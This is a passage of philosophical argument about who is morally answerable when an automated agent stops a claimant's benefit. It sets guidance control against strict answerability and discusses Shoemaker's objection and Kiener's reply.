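A claimant could object that under these proposals nobody decided his case. A council approved the system, a manager set its limits and an official inspects its results every month, but nobody read his file and was able to change the decision because of what it contained. By Fischer's standard, no individual had guidance control of the decision to stop his benefit.

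Baum and colleagues accept that a principal who delegates work to an agent gives up control of its individual actions. They think we should ask whether the agenda protected what her role required her to protect, and whether she inspected and revised it as carefully as the risks demanded. If harm of a kind she was supposed to guard against occurs anyway, she must answer for it even if she did nothing wrong. They call this strict moral answerability, an idea Kiener developed earlier. It means she owes the people affected an explanation, and is open to blame only if she can neither justify what happened nor offer an excuse.

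The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, which seems to mean they are not answerable for harm they could not have foreseen. Kiener replies that the principal had an earlier opportunity because she could take precautions against harm of that general kind, and taking precautions counts as responding to the reasons for avoiding such harm.

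This gives the claimant someone to question, but answerability without fault is weaker than the responsibility that guidance control is supposed to ground. The principal can owe him an explanation even if she had no guidance control over the decision about him. She did have guidance control over the agenda, though, so if she wrote it carelessly, she can be blameworthy for what followed because it traces back to her carelessness.

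How much the claimant loses depends on how individual review worked before. If the caseworker had time to read his file and could have recognised the error, removing her takes away someone who would have responded to his circumstances. If she had 72 seconds and rarely caught a planted error, probably nobody was controlling the decision even then. An agency can also keep individual review for people who contest a decision, and a caseworker who decided such a case on its merits would have guidance control of the outcome.
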